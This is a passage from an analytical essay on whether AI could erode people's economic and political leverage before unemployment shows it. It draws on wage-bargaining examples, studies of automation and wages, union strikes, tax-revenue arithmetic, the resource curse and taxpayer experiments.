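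The same essay makes a case for waiting. A gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops, and people could use powerful AI to help solve it. This argument is persuasive if everyone stands to lose, because the people in charge would then want a solution too. But if power concentrates in their hands, the people who most want to reverse the process may no longer be able to.

*How to Count AIs* relies on voters and legislators to correct the problem. A member of Kulveit's group responds to this kind of objection in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. Critics often assume that one part of society will correct another, for example that the state will regulate the economy or that culture will restrain the state. Each of these is plausible by itself, but the economy, the state and culture would all be growing less dependent on people at the same time.

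### Sharing or repression

The dispute is partly about what owners would do if sharing and refusing both became expensive. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, study this in a formal model. Owners of capital control the state, and workers can revolt and seize the capital. Without redistribution or repression, and ignoring the direct costs of revolt, the owners keep power with probability

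(total wages / total capital income) / *β*,

where *β* measures how attractive a successful revolt is. If *β* is 2, this probability is 75% when workers receive 60% of national income and 33% when they receive 40%.

By this measure, automation makes workers more threatening, which seems to count against premise 4. Owners can respond by sharing more, but the cost grows as automation spreads. Under one set of the paper's parameter values, the owners' preferred tax rate rises from 37.5% when workers receive 60% of income to 50% when they receive none.

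Owners can also pay for repression, which costs a fixed share of output. Suppose a fully automated economy produces 100, and repression costs 60 and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt. The owners can expect to keep

0.95 × 40 = 38.

If they instead share half of output and keep power with a probability of 60%, they can expect

0.60 × 50 = 30.

The elite choose repression, even though it uses up 60% of the economy's output. If the threat were weaker and sharing kept them in power 83% of the time, they could expect about 42 and would share. A strong threat leads to concessions in the 2000 model, where the elite cannot use force, but it can lead to repression in this one. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI surveillance may make repression cheaper.

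They also ask whether democracy would survive. In a highly automated economy with the same costs of repression, owners would support a coup if voters could tax them at more than 62%. If repression cost only 20% of output, that threshold would fall to 24%. The vote protects people only while it is expensive to remove, like the court in the earlier example. Owners might also keep elections but change what voters want. In *Polarization by Design* (2025), AI makes persuasion cheaper for elites who need majority approval.

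The model of repression is a warning about incentives rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the state cares only about owners and that owners consider only the present. Real governments have responded in different ways. Mexico repressed miners when fears of displacement grew, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. Brazil combined repression with redistribution during land protests in the 1990s. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a model by Roy and Saha in which workers vote on automation itself. The workers choose either full automation with redistribution or moderate automation without it, depending on their skills and the technology's productivity.

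*Automation and Repression* also leaves out strikes. In its model, the potential rebels are such a small part of the workforce that losing their labor hardly matters, so workers can win only by overthrowing the owners. Real workers can impose large costs on employers just by staying home, if they are hard to replace.

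## Whether workers lose leverage before they lose jobs

For labor, premise 4 requires workers to lose leverage on a large scale while they still have jobs. This is possible because their leverage depends on the price and quality of a replacement, not on how many people have jobs.

### A wage bargain with AI in reserve

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 and could earn 40 elsewhere. If the worker leaves, the firm makes nothing. The two sides therefore have 60 more together than apart. If they split this gain equally, the worker earns 40 + 30 = 70 and the firm keeps 30.

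Now suppose an AI system can do the same job for 60. If wage talks fail, the firm can use the system and make 40, so reaching an agreement makes the two sides only 20 better off in total. Half of that goes to the worker, whose wage falls to 40 + 10 = 50. The firm keeps the worker, because 50 is less than 60, and may never buy the system.

If the worker could earn *A* elsewhere and the cheapest replacement costs *R*, the wage is (*A* + *R*) / 2. If the worker leaves, the firm loses (*R* − *A*) / 2, which is a simple measure of the worker's leverage.

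| Cost of the replacement | Wage | Firm's loss if the worker leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no better than having no replacement) | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |

Once AI can do the job for less than 40, the firm switches to AI and the job disappears. In this model, the worker loses all leverage before the first dismissal, so unemployment gives no warning. The labor share does, because it has already fallen from 70% to 50% when AI can do the job for 60. That warning comes late only if pay adjusts slowly, as it often does, since many people renegotiate at most once a year and union contracts can run for several years.

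The 40 that the worker could earn elsewhere may fall too. *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, describes an economy in which small firms with human staff survive as long as AI systems coordinate poorly in large groups. Once coordination improves past a threshold, large AI firms undercut these small firms and force them to close, and wages drop sharply. The paper points out that even a small employer can keep wages up, so its closure may matter more than its share of output suggests. In the example, if outside pay fell to 20 while AI still cost 60, the wage would fall to 40.

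Lower wages protect jobs because they reduce what a firm saves by automating. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), this feedback can push the wages of people who keep their jobs close to the cost of the AI that would replace them. Employment could then stay stable because workers have lost leverage.

### Robots, unions and pay

Economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu fitted a more detailed model of this bargain to American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. They summarized the results in the San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019). The labor share fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In their model, it would have been about 59.5% in 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so automation accounts for half of the decline.

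Automation also lowers unemployment in Leduc and Liu's model, because a firm is more willing to open a position if a machine can fill it when no suitable applicant appears. In the later version, *Automation, Bargaining Power* (2024), the threat of automation grows in booms and holds wages down just when a shortage of workers should push them up. But Leduc and Liu inferred these threats from national statistics rather than observing them directly, and other changes, such as the decline of unions, also affected those statistics.

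*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud 2019) provides more direct evidence. It combines an American household survey with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work, and finds that the threat of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, and the wage example suggests why. A union that wins 80% of the gain from agreement gets a wage of 88 when the firm cannot replace its members, and 56 when AI could replace them at a cost of 60. Its members lose 32, compared with 20 for a worker who splits the gain equally.

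In Germany, unions seem to have protected workers' leverage. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, compared what manufacturing workers added to revenue with what they earned from 1997 to 2018. Greater exposure to industrial robots had no significant effect on this gap overall, but it widened the gap for workers with routine tasks in East German districts where few workers had union coverage. For routine workers who received the national average of 77 cents per euro of revenue they added, one more robot per 1,000 workers would have cut that to about 75 cents.

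That result covers one of twelve groups that Byambasuren examined, so it may be partly due to chance. The robot figures also can't fully separate the threat of automation from its use. Still, the two studies are compatible, because union members have more pay to lose but their unions can also make them harder to replace.

Employment did not reliably reflect these changes. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) reviews evidence that robots displaced German manufacturing workers without a comparable fall in total local employment, because services grew and fewer young people entered manufacturing. In Japan, cheaper robots let firms expand and hire more people.

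### Pay and hiring since ChatGPT

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) is the study closest to the wage example. It uses federal data for 2018 to 2025 on 431 occupations in industries such as finance and information, ranked by the share of tasks that language models could do or speed up. It compares occupations within the same industry before and after ChatGPT's release. In 2025, median pay in a highly exposed occupation (at the 90th percentile of exposure) was 4.9% lower than it would have been with low exposure (at the 10th). The study found no detectable change in employment.

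In a second set of data, drawn largely from online résumés and job advertisements, the same difference in exposure lowered starting pay by 10.8%. It also cut the yearly rate of moves to another job by 2.8 percentage points, a drop of more than a quarter. Moves into lasting joblessness did not change. Exposed workers' decisions to leave also came to depend less on pay. Azar and colleagues conclude that these workers have fewer good alternatives and their employers have gained power over wages.

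These losses are relative to other occupations and are much smaller than the drop from 70 to 50. Other causes may also contribute. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) also found slower wage growth in exposed occupations, but a gap more than half as large already existed between 2015 and 2019. Azar and colleagues saw no systematic difference in the years just before ChatGPT, and they accounted for remote work and industry-wide shocks. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found instead that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations and unemployment did not change.

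*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford study of young workers that Tawil cited, now uses records through June 2026 for millions of employees from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the most exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the others. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them.

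Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed occupations, even for newly hired young workers. Employers adjusted the number of jobs and left pay alone, the reverse of the wage example. The pay result also conflicts with the drop in starting pay that Azar and colleagues found. The evidence favors the Stanford result because payroll records show what firms paid, while the résumé data include many estimated wages. But the payroll figures omit bonuses, overtime and stock, which matter most in the highly paid occupations that AI affects most.

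The fall in hiring is uncertain. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a national survey that ran to 2024, the gap was about 2 points, compared with 13 in similar payroll data. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the deterioration to before the technology spread.

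In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked for the same pattern in the household survey behind the unemployment rate. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. Some of those who weren't hired may have stayed in other jobs or returned to school.

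It is unclear whether AI has lowered pay, hiring, both or neither. If it has lowered either, the effect has not appeared in unemployment figures. A decline in hiring weakens workers' collective position over time, because people who are not hired cannot pressure employers by withholding work.

### Two disputes over automation

A strike shows more directly what workers can withhold. If it would otherwise stop $10 million of output a week, but AI can keep up 80% of the work, the employer loses only $2 million a week. This requires the employer to switch to AI quickly, because a machine that takes three years to install doesn't help in a three-month strike.

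In 2023, about 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days. AI could not yet write scripts good enough to replace them, and many productions stopped. The Writers Guild of America valued the resulting contract at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike. Under the contract, studios can't treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it. They also can't have AI produce a first draft and then pay a person the lower rate for a rewrite.

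These terms protected the pay for a writing job more than the job itself. The guild counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one, but the strike and cuts in streaming budgets explain much of that drop, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect. The contract ran only until May 1, 2026, when the studios could reopen the AI terms with much stronger models available.

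American dockworkers won a longer guarantee. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas. Employers agreed within three days to raise wages by about 62% over six years, and the union suspended the strike while they negotiated over automation. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 bars fully automated terminals until September 2030. Employers may introduce some semi-automated equipment, with staffing guarantees. In November 2025, the union helped host a conference in Lisbon to organize dockworkers' unions around the world against automation.

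Automated terminals already operated in Rotterdam and China, so machines could do the dockworkers' jobs. The dockworkers still had leverage because employers would have needed time to rebuild the ports, and each day of closure did damage. Software can replace workers much faster than automated cranes can. A strike by office workers could therefore lose its force soon after a capable AI system appeared, if the employer had already organized its work so that the system could take over.

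Both unions used their leverage to make later replacement harder. In the wage example, if a contract adds 30 to the cost of using AI, the cost of a replacement rises from 60 to 90 and the wage rises from 50 to 65. The protection lasts only until the contract expires, when the union has to defend it with whatever leverage remains.

### From the workplace to politics

Premise 4 also covers people's power over governments. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig studied one link between that power and work. They recorded which social groups dominated about 200 mass campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006, then compared how often democracy followed.

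Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig found that campaigns led by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely to bring democracy than other campaigns. The result for industrial workers held up well against alternative explanations, while the evidence for the middle class was mixed. The researchers argue that industrial workers had a reason to want democracy and the means to press for it, including strikes and organizations that could mobilize many people.

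If AI made strikes harmless, workers would lose one of those means but could keep their organizations. The study therefore supports premise 4 less strongly than it first appears to. Countries with many industrial workers also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, and winning democracy under a dictatorship is a different task from securing payments in an existing democracy. The office workers whom AI affects first may still be in a worse position than the factory workers in the study, because most American office workers have no union. If they lived on a basic income, they would keep some influence as consumers, but Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, doesn't expect that influence to be large.

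### Is technology to blame?

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, thinks this line of argument exaggerates technology's role. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame policy for the slow growth of most Americans' wages since 1979. They say lawmakers failed to protect the right to organize, let inflation erode the minimum wage, and tolerated high unemployment for long periods.

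Bivens and Zipperer's best evidence comes from the late 1990s, when the internet spread quickly and productivity growth accelerated, but wages grew strongly because unemployment was unusually low. They add that economists who blame technology for rising inequality usually assume competitive labor markets, in which employers have no power over wages. Under that assumption, only a shift in supply or demand can explain the rise, so these economists blame technology almost by default.

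Their remedies would help the worker in the wage example. Better unemployment benefits or plentiful jobs might raise the worker's alternative from 40 to 55, which would raise the wage from 50 to 57.50. A union that won 80% of the gain would instead raise the wage from 50 to 56. But neither could raise it above 60, because the firm would then switch to AI. If AI cost 30, a wage above 30 would require something that made replacement more expensive or illegal.

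The disagreement is therefore largely about how cheap and capable AI will become. EPI's account fits a past in which machines could do only part of most jobs. Bivens and Zipperer accept that AI could be different but see no evidence of it yet. In a May 2026 discussion, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) still described its level of alarm as low. It suggested a tax on tokens to slow the use of AI, which would make replacing workers more expensive. It also said that ownership would have to be redistributed if AI did devalue labor on an unprecedented scale.

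Even if EPI is right about the cause, the history it describes supports part of premise 4, because it shows that workers can lose bargaining power for decades without a lasting rise in unemployment. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, concludes that workers should get new powers now. It calls for employers to disclose their use of AI and consult or even negotiate with staff before introducing it.

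### Workers whom AI makes harder to replace

AI can also raise a worker's leverage. Suppose AI does most of a job but an expert must still complete one essential step, and the expert's output rises from 100 to 300. If nobody else can do that step, the expert's wage rises from 70 to 170, and the firm would lose 130 if the expert left. A strike by a few such experts could stop far more production than before.

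In the Stanford payroll data, employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used AI to assist their work, especially for experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks but complements skills that come from practice. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average US wages while reducing labor's share of income, though wages in some sectors could fall.

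This is a serious objection to premise 4 if the premise covers all workers at once. Some workers may gain leverage for years, but the gain depends on their scarcity. If another person could do the essential step for 60, the expert's wage would be 50 again, however much the firm produced. People whom AI displaces from other work may train for the remaining tasks and compete for them. Firms also have the strongest reason to automate the step that costs them most. And if only a few experts gain leverage, they may use it for themselves instead of demanding a share for everyone.

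### Signs that come before unemployment

No single statistic measures labor leverage, but several could change before many people are out of work.

| Measure | Sign of lost leverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pay in exposed occupations | Falls relative to other occupations | Studies disagree on whether it has fallen |
| Moves from one job to another | Become rarer | Also decline when the whole economy slows |
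| Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 | Falls in exposed occupations | Education and the pandemic may explain part of it |
| Effect of pay on the decision to leave a job | Becomes weaker | Takes detailed data and difficult estimates |
| Output that employers maintain during strikes | Rises | Large strikes are rare |
| Tasks AI could do but firms still give to people | Increase | Speeding up a task is not the same as replacing a worker |

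The last measure comes closest to the AI held in reserve in the wage example. Massenkoff and McCrory report that language models could in theory at least double the speed of 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while actual use of Anthropic's Claude covered 33%. Workers' leverage depends partly on what AI could do, while job losses depend more on what it is actually used for.

Some economists measure workers' bargaining power by the cost of job loss, the income a worker would expect to lose after dismissal. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that a higher cost weakens workers and explains much of the labor share's decline. With AI, however, this cost could fall even as workers lose leverage. In the wage example, the worker stands to lose 30 before AI arrives (70 − 40) and only 10 afterwards (50 − 40),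 because the wage has already fallen. The measure works better when AI reduces what people could earn elsewhere. If that alone fell from 40 to 20, the wage would drop from 70 to 60 and the cost of job loss would rise from 30 to 40.

Azar and colleagues used annual federal wage data, which are slow for a trigger. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a monthly dashboard of labor market conditions by age and AI exposure, and job advertisement data can be nearly as current.

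Such measures could trigger a program years earlier than unemployment would. Azar and colleagues found a significant wage gap by 2024, while unemployment was still far below the proposed triggers in late 2026. But a relative pay loss of about 5% is weak grounds for starting a large program, especially when payroll records don't show it. Lawmakers could require starting pay, job moves and entry-level hiring to worsen together in the occupations most exposed to AI. That would reduce false alarms, but it would miss a loss of leverage that appeared only in pay, as in the wage example.

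## Whether the state's need for taxpayers survives

People also have leverage over the state because most of its revenue comes from taxing what they earn and spend. AI raises two worries that are easy to confuse. The state could run short of money to share, or it could get plenty of money from AI and pay less attention to its people because it no longer needs their taxes. The remedies can conflict, because a large tax on AI companies would raise money to share but make the state less dependent on everyone else's taxes.

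### How much money would be left

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxing work. Payroll taxes supply about 36% of the total and individual income taxes about 49%. Only a fifth of the individual income tax revenue comes from business and investment income.

Suppose a government taxes labor income at 25% and capital income at 12%, and the economy's output starts at 100.

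| | Labor share 60% | Labor share 40% | Labor share 40%, output up 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on labor income | 15.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Tax on capital income | 4.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| Total revenue | 19.8 | 17.2 | 22.4 |

When the labor share falls from 60% to 40%, revenue falls from 19.8% to 17.2% of output. Output would have to grow by about 15% to keep total revenue unchanged. If it grows by 30%, total revenue rises by 13%, but the government depends less on workers for it, because they pay 13% less than before and their share of the total falls from 76% to 58%.

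More revenue may still not be enough, since many public costs grow with the economy. To keep collecting 19.8% of output, this government would have to raise its tax on capital income from 12% to 16.3%. It could tax work more heavily instead, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

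*s* / (1 + *εs*),

where *s* is the labor share and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output at a labor share of 60%, 33% at a share of 40%, and less than 10% at a share of 10%. It approaches zero as capital's share approaches one, even if the government taxes away nearly all of people's wages. These are shares of output, so in a fast-growing economy wages and the taxes on them could still rise in dollars.

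The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes shifting taxes toward capital, considers the worry overblown. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* calculates how far the labor share would have to fall before annual revenue dropped below its starting level of $4.7 trillion. In the first year, the share would have to fall from 57% to about 52%. Because economic growth adds revenue, the share would have to fall to about 21% by year ten. From the 1950s to 2023, it mostly stayed between 57% and 64%.

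Two simplifications in this calculation work in opposite directions. The growth rate, roughly 4.5% a year, appears to include inflation, so revenue could hold steady in dollars while buying much less. With 2% growth after inflation, the threshold in year ten would be about 39%. But ITIF counts no tax on the income that shifts from workers to owners. If owners paid half the workers' rate on it, the threshold would drop back to about 21%. Requiring revenue only to keep its starting value is also a low standard, since after ten years of 2% growth that revenue would have fallen from about 17% of output to 14%.

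*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) makes a fuller estimate from Congressional Budget Office projections. In the most disruptive of its four scenarios, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than projected. After 30 years, output is about 35% higher, unemployment is 2 points higher and labor force participation is 4 points lower. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

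Without these changes, federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP to 175%, compared with about 126% in the scenario. If high-paid workers shared the gains with the owners, debt would be about 81% of GDP, because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 25.9% on a mix of capital and labor income, compared with 15% on the extra capital income.

Much of this improvement could fail to happen. In the mildest scenario, debt falls by 39% of GDP relative to the projection. Slower growth in spending accounts for 30 of those 39 points, and higher revenue for only 2. Social Security, for instance, raises the benefits of people who have already retired in line with prices, so their benefits grow more slowly than national income. Congress has usually let most other spending keep pace with the economy, and if it does so again, the savings will not appear.

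On these estimates, AI is more likely to improve the federal budget than to ruin it, but existing taxes would not pay for large-scale sharing. Dynan and colleagues estimate that giving every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. The money would exist, but the government would have to tax its new owners to get it.

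### The intelligence curse

A government may lose interest in its people even if it has plenty of revenue. According to an argument known as the intelligence curse, governments and companies look after ordinary people both because they bring in money and because they can affect who holds power. AI that replaced most labor would remove the first reason.

Suppose a training program costs the government $10,000 per person and raises each person's lifetime earnings by $50,000 in today's money. At a tax rate of 25%, the government gets $12,500 back, so the program pays for itself. If AI reduced the gain in earnings to $20,000, the government would get back only $5,000. It would then need another reason to run the program, such as concern for the trainees or fear of losing their votes.

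The argument takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. Their governments can fund themselves from these resources whether or not the population is educated and productive. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Supporters of the argument would take a shift toward Saudi Arabia's kind of dependence, with AI companies in place of oil, as a sign that the curse had begun.

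They expect AI's effect to be stronger than oil's. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people as soldiers, officials and oil workers. AI could eventually do those jobs too.

But oil states treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, slightly more than $8,000 per person a year, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which leads some rulers to buy support with public services. If AI surveillance removed that threat, more rulers might govern as Equatorial Guinea's did.

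### Oil and democracy

*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews political scientists' research on whether oil wealth protects rulers from their people, and finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. A common explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and hand out favors.

Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed each country as its reliance on oil and minerals changed, and found no sign that such reliance undermined democracy. They used this method because oil producers differ from other countries in many ways, and simply comparing the two groups can make the effects of those differences look like effects of oil. The version they published in 2011 used data going back to 1800.

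Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed those data and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for counting a country as a producer from $100 to $500 of oil income per person. They also found the effect when they used the same kind of within-country comparison as Haber and Menaldo.

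On one account, oil became an obstacle to democracy only in the 1970s, when it began to finance the state. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Much else in world politics changed during those years, so the timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

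The finding implies that the state will still depend on other people's taxes as long as AI companies keep most of their profits. Once it taxes AI heavily, it will have the most money to share but can stop depending on those taxpayers.

The research on oil mostly concerns whether dictatorships become democracies, so it is a better guide to China than to the United States. For an established democracy, the closest comparison is Norway, which had been stable since its independence in 1905 and had an honest, capable civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway may not be an exception, because Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

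This is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But oil supplies only about 30% of Norway's public revenue, and Norwegians' work still supports much of the rest. There has not yet been a democracy that didn't need its people's work.

### Experiments with taxpayers

The oil comparison combines two effects. People who pay less tax may demand less from the government, and a government that needs them less may ignore their demands. Field experiments have tested the first effect.

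In 2015, the province of Kasaï Central in the Democratic Republic of Congo lost a diamond-rich territory when the country redrew its provinces. The provincial government's revenue fell by 40%, and it turned to its residents to make up the loss. In 2016, it sent tax collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighborhoods of Kananga, a city of about a million people. They registered every property owner and asked for a yearly tax, about $2 for most households. Owners in the other neighborhoods were still supposed to pay at the tax office, but almost nobody did.

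Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, compared 356 neighborhoods after the tax campaign. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also raised the share of residents who attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government by about 5 percentage points, or 31%. Taking part cost people about a day's household income in time and transport. Participation was measured an average of eight months after the collectors' visit, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

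Some of this looks like bargaining. At the meetings, many residents demanded better services in return for future payments. One complained about erosion that the government had ignored and asked, "so why should we pay?" But people who had already paid, and so had no payment left to withhold, also took part. Weigel found signs of a second explanation, that the campaign convinced residents the government was capable enough to be worth petitioning.

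ICTD, a research center on taxation in developing countries, cautions that many of these residents were being asked to pay property tax for the first time, so the experiment's results cannot be used to predict how people respond to later changes. AI would also do the opposite of the experiment, shrinking the tax bills of people who have paid for decades. They might keep making demands of the government out of habit.

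Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, compared taxes with windfalls in an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that was funded mainly by transfers from the central government and expected money from oil and gas. Some participants received 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) for their time and gave up 4,000 as a simulated tax. The others received 10,000 and paid nothing, so everyone kept the same amount. Canvassers then presented the district's budget, emphasizing taxes to the first group and windfalls to the second.

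The people who had paid were more willing to monitor the government and more likely to withdraw support from the incumbent, but there was little evidence that they were more willing to take part in politics. Other researchers reran the analysis and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications.

Windfalls made people less inclined to seek information about the government, but no more tolerant of waste once they learned of it. A government funded by AI revenue might therefore stay under some pressure if the law required it to publish its spending. Journalists or auditors would need to bring those figures to the public, since people would be less likely to look for them.

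The simulated tax seems to have worked by making people feel that the budget was partly theirs. If that feeling is what matters, people might develop it about AI revenue too. In Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, Alvarado et al. (2024) varied both the source of the money and people's sense of owning it. They found this sense easier to influence for taxes than for mining fees. People who are told that AI's profits belong to them may feel less ownership than people who have paid a tax.

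These experiments provide evidence about what citizens demand, but not about whether governments give in. The second question matters more for tax leverage, and the evidence on it comes mainly from oil states and from history.

### Whether tax data would give a warning

Premise 4, that the public loses power before economic statistics reveal it, is less likely to hold for tax leverage than for labor leverage. In the earlier wage example, AI held in reserve moved 20 from the worker's wage to the firm's profit. With wages taxed at 25% and profits at 12%, the worker's tax falls from 17.50 to 12.50 and the firm's rises from 3.60 to 6, so the change appears in government receipts while the worker still has the job.

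Lawmakers could base a trigger on those receipts. With the same tax rates, a policy set to start when workers supplied less than 65% of revenue would do so when labor's share of income fell below about 47%, regardless of unemployment. But tax changes would also affect the trigger. If Congress raised the tax on capital, workers' share of revenue would fall even if their incomes had not changed.

A government needs workers' taxes as long as they provide most of its money, so the leverage this gives workers should decline gradually and visibly. The main exception is spending that pays off slowly. Children who start school today will begin paying taxes in about 15 years. If a government expects AI to do their jobs by then, it loses its financial reason to educate them now, even while their parents still supply three quarters of its revenue.

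### Taxing owners who can leave

As the labor share falls, more tax revenue has to come from owners of capital, who can often move it abroad. Dynan and colleagues note that a country that raises its capital tax by itself gains less revenue and loses more growth than it would if other countries raised theirs too. In the revenue example, raising the rate from 12% to 16.3% would bring in no extra revenue if slightly more than a quarter of capital income left the country. Owners who can threaten to move their capital gain much the same leverage that workers lose.

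The threat that wealthy residents will leave is not always decisive. Dynan and colleagues cite estimates that California's billionaires paid 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. The economists behind these estimates, two of whom publicly backed a proposed state wealth tax, calculated that a permanent tax could raise substantial revenue even after some billionaires moved away.

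Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption while people still do most of the consuming. A company cannot escape such a tax by moving its data centers, because the tax applies where its customers buy. If the United States raised all its current revenue this way, the average rate would be about 37.5%. They would also tax AI tokens, but only those that consumers buy, because taxing business use would discourage productive investment.

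A consumption tax protects the state's revenue better than it protects taxpayers' leverage over the state. Someone who lived on a public payment of $20,000 and spent all of it would pay $5,455 in tax at that rate. The government would only be taking back part of its own money, and it could save the other $14,545 by ending the payment. It therefore wouldn't depend on this person for revenue, even though they pay tax.

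### Reform before or after the shift

Korinek and Lockwood want governments to strengthen consumption taxes now but postpone taxes on computing power and robots, because they think these taxes would slow the growth that pays for everything else. Korinek held an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic when they wrote this. ITIF would not redesign the tax system, partly because it fears that higher taxes on capital would help China. If the labor share stays near its historical range, waiting does little harm and avoids damage to investment.

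Dynan and colleagues also see a benefit in waiting, because lawmakers could then aim their policies at problems that had appeared. But they note that when competition from China hurt American manufacturing towns, much of the policy debate came after the damage was entrenched. Waiting for proof that AI's gains go mainly to wealthy owners could rule out some policies. One of their suggestions is a trigger that starts public purchases of company shares when capital's share of income passes a set level.

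A late tax can still raise revenue. Dynan and colleagues note that a consumption tax could capture extraordinary profits after owners had made them, as long as the owners had not yet spent most of the money. Korinek and Lockwood add that an unexpected increase in such a tax acts as a levy on existing wealth. This supports premise 1. The deadline is political, because owners would have more to lose from a late tax and more money to fight it.

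Korinek and Lockwood's model of a more distant future shows most clearly why that deadline matters. In it, AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the economy, so the government taxes the capital instead. Taxing more now leaves less capital to grow. Under the model's simplest assumptions, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

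Suppose the capital starts at 100 and grows by 20% a year before tax. In the first year, a 4% tax would raise 4.80 for the public and a 10% tax would raise 12. The lower tax lets the capital grow faster, and from the sixteenth year it raises more each year than the higher tax. But if the public could no longer collect the tax after ten years, the 4% tax would have raised 98 in total and the 10% tax 174. A public that doubts it can keep collecting has reason to take more early, even if that slows growth, or to take ownership instead, for example through a sovereign wealth fund.

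## Whether votes can replace lost economic leverage

In a democracy, the public has reason to expect that it can keep collecting a share of AI's gains, because a person who earns nothing and pays no income tax has the same vote as a high earner. If AI put most people out of work, they would be a majority and could elect a government that taxed AI's owners and shared the money. If votes are enough, the decline in people's leverage as workers and taxpayers matters much less, and the trigger for policies that share AI's gains can safely fire late.

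### Paying people who don't work

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor it doesn't value highly, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They know of no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing indefinitely, even once robots did all the work.

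The explanation starts with a rich citizen who cheats on taxes. Other rich people keep paying, and their taxes fund the legal system that forces the cheater to pay. They keep paying because the system would do the same to any of them who stopped.

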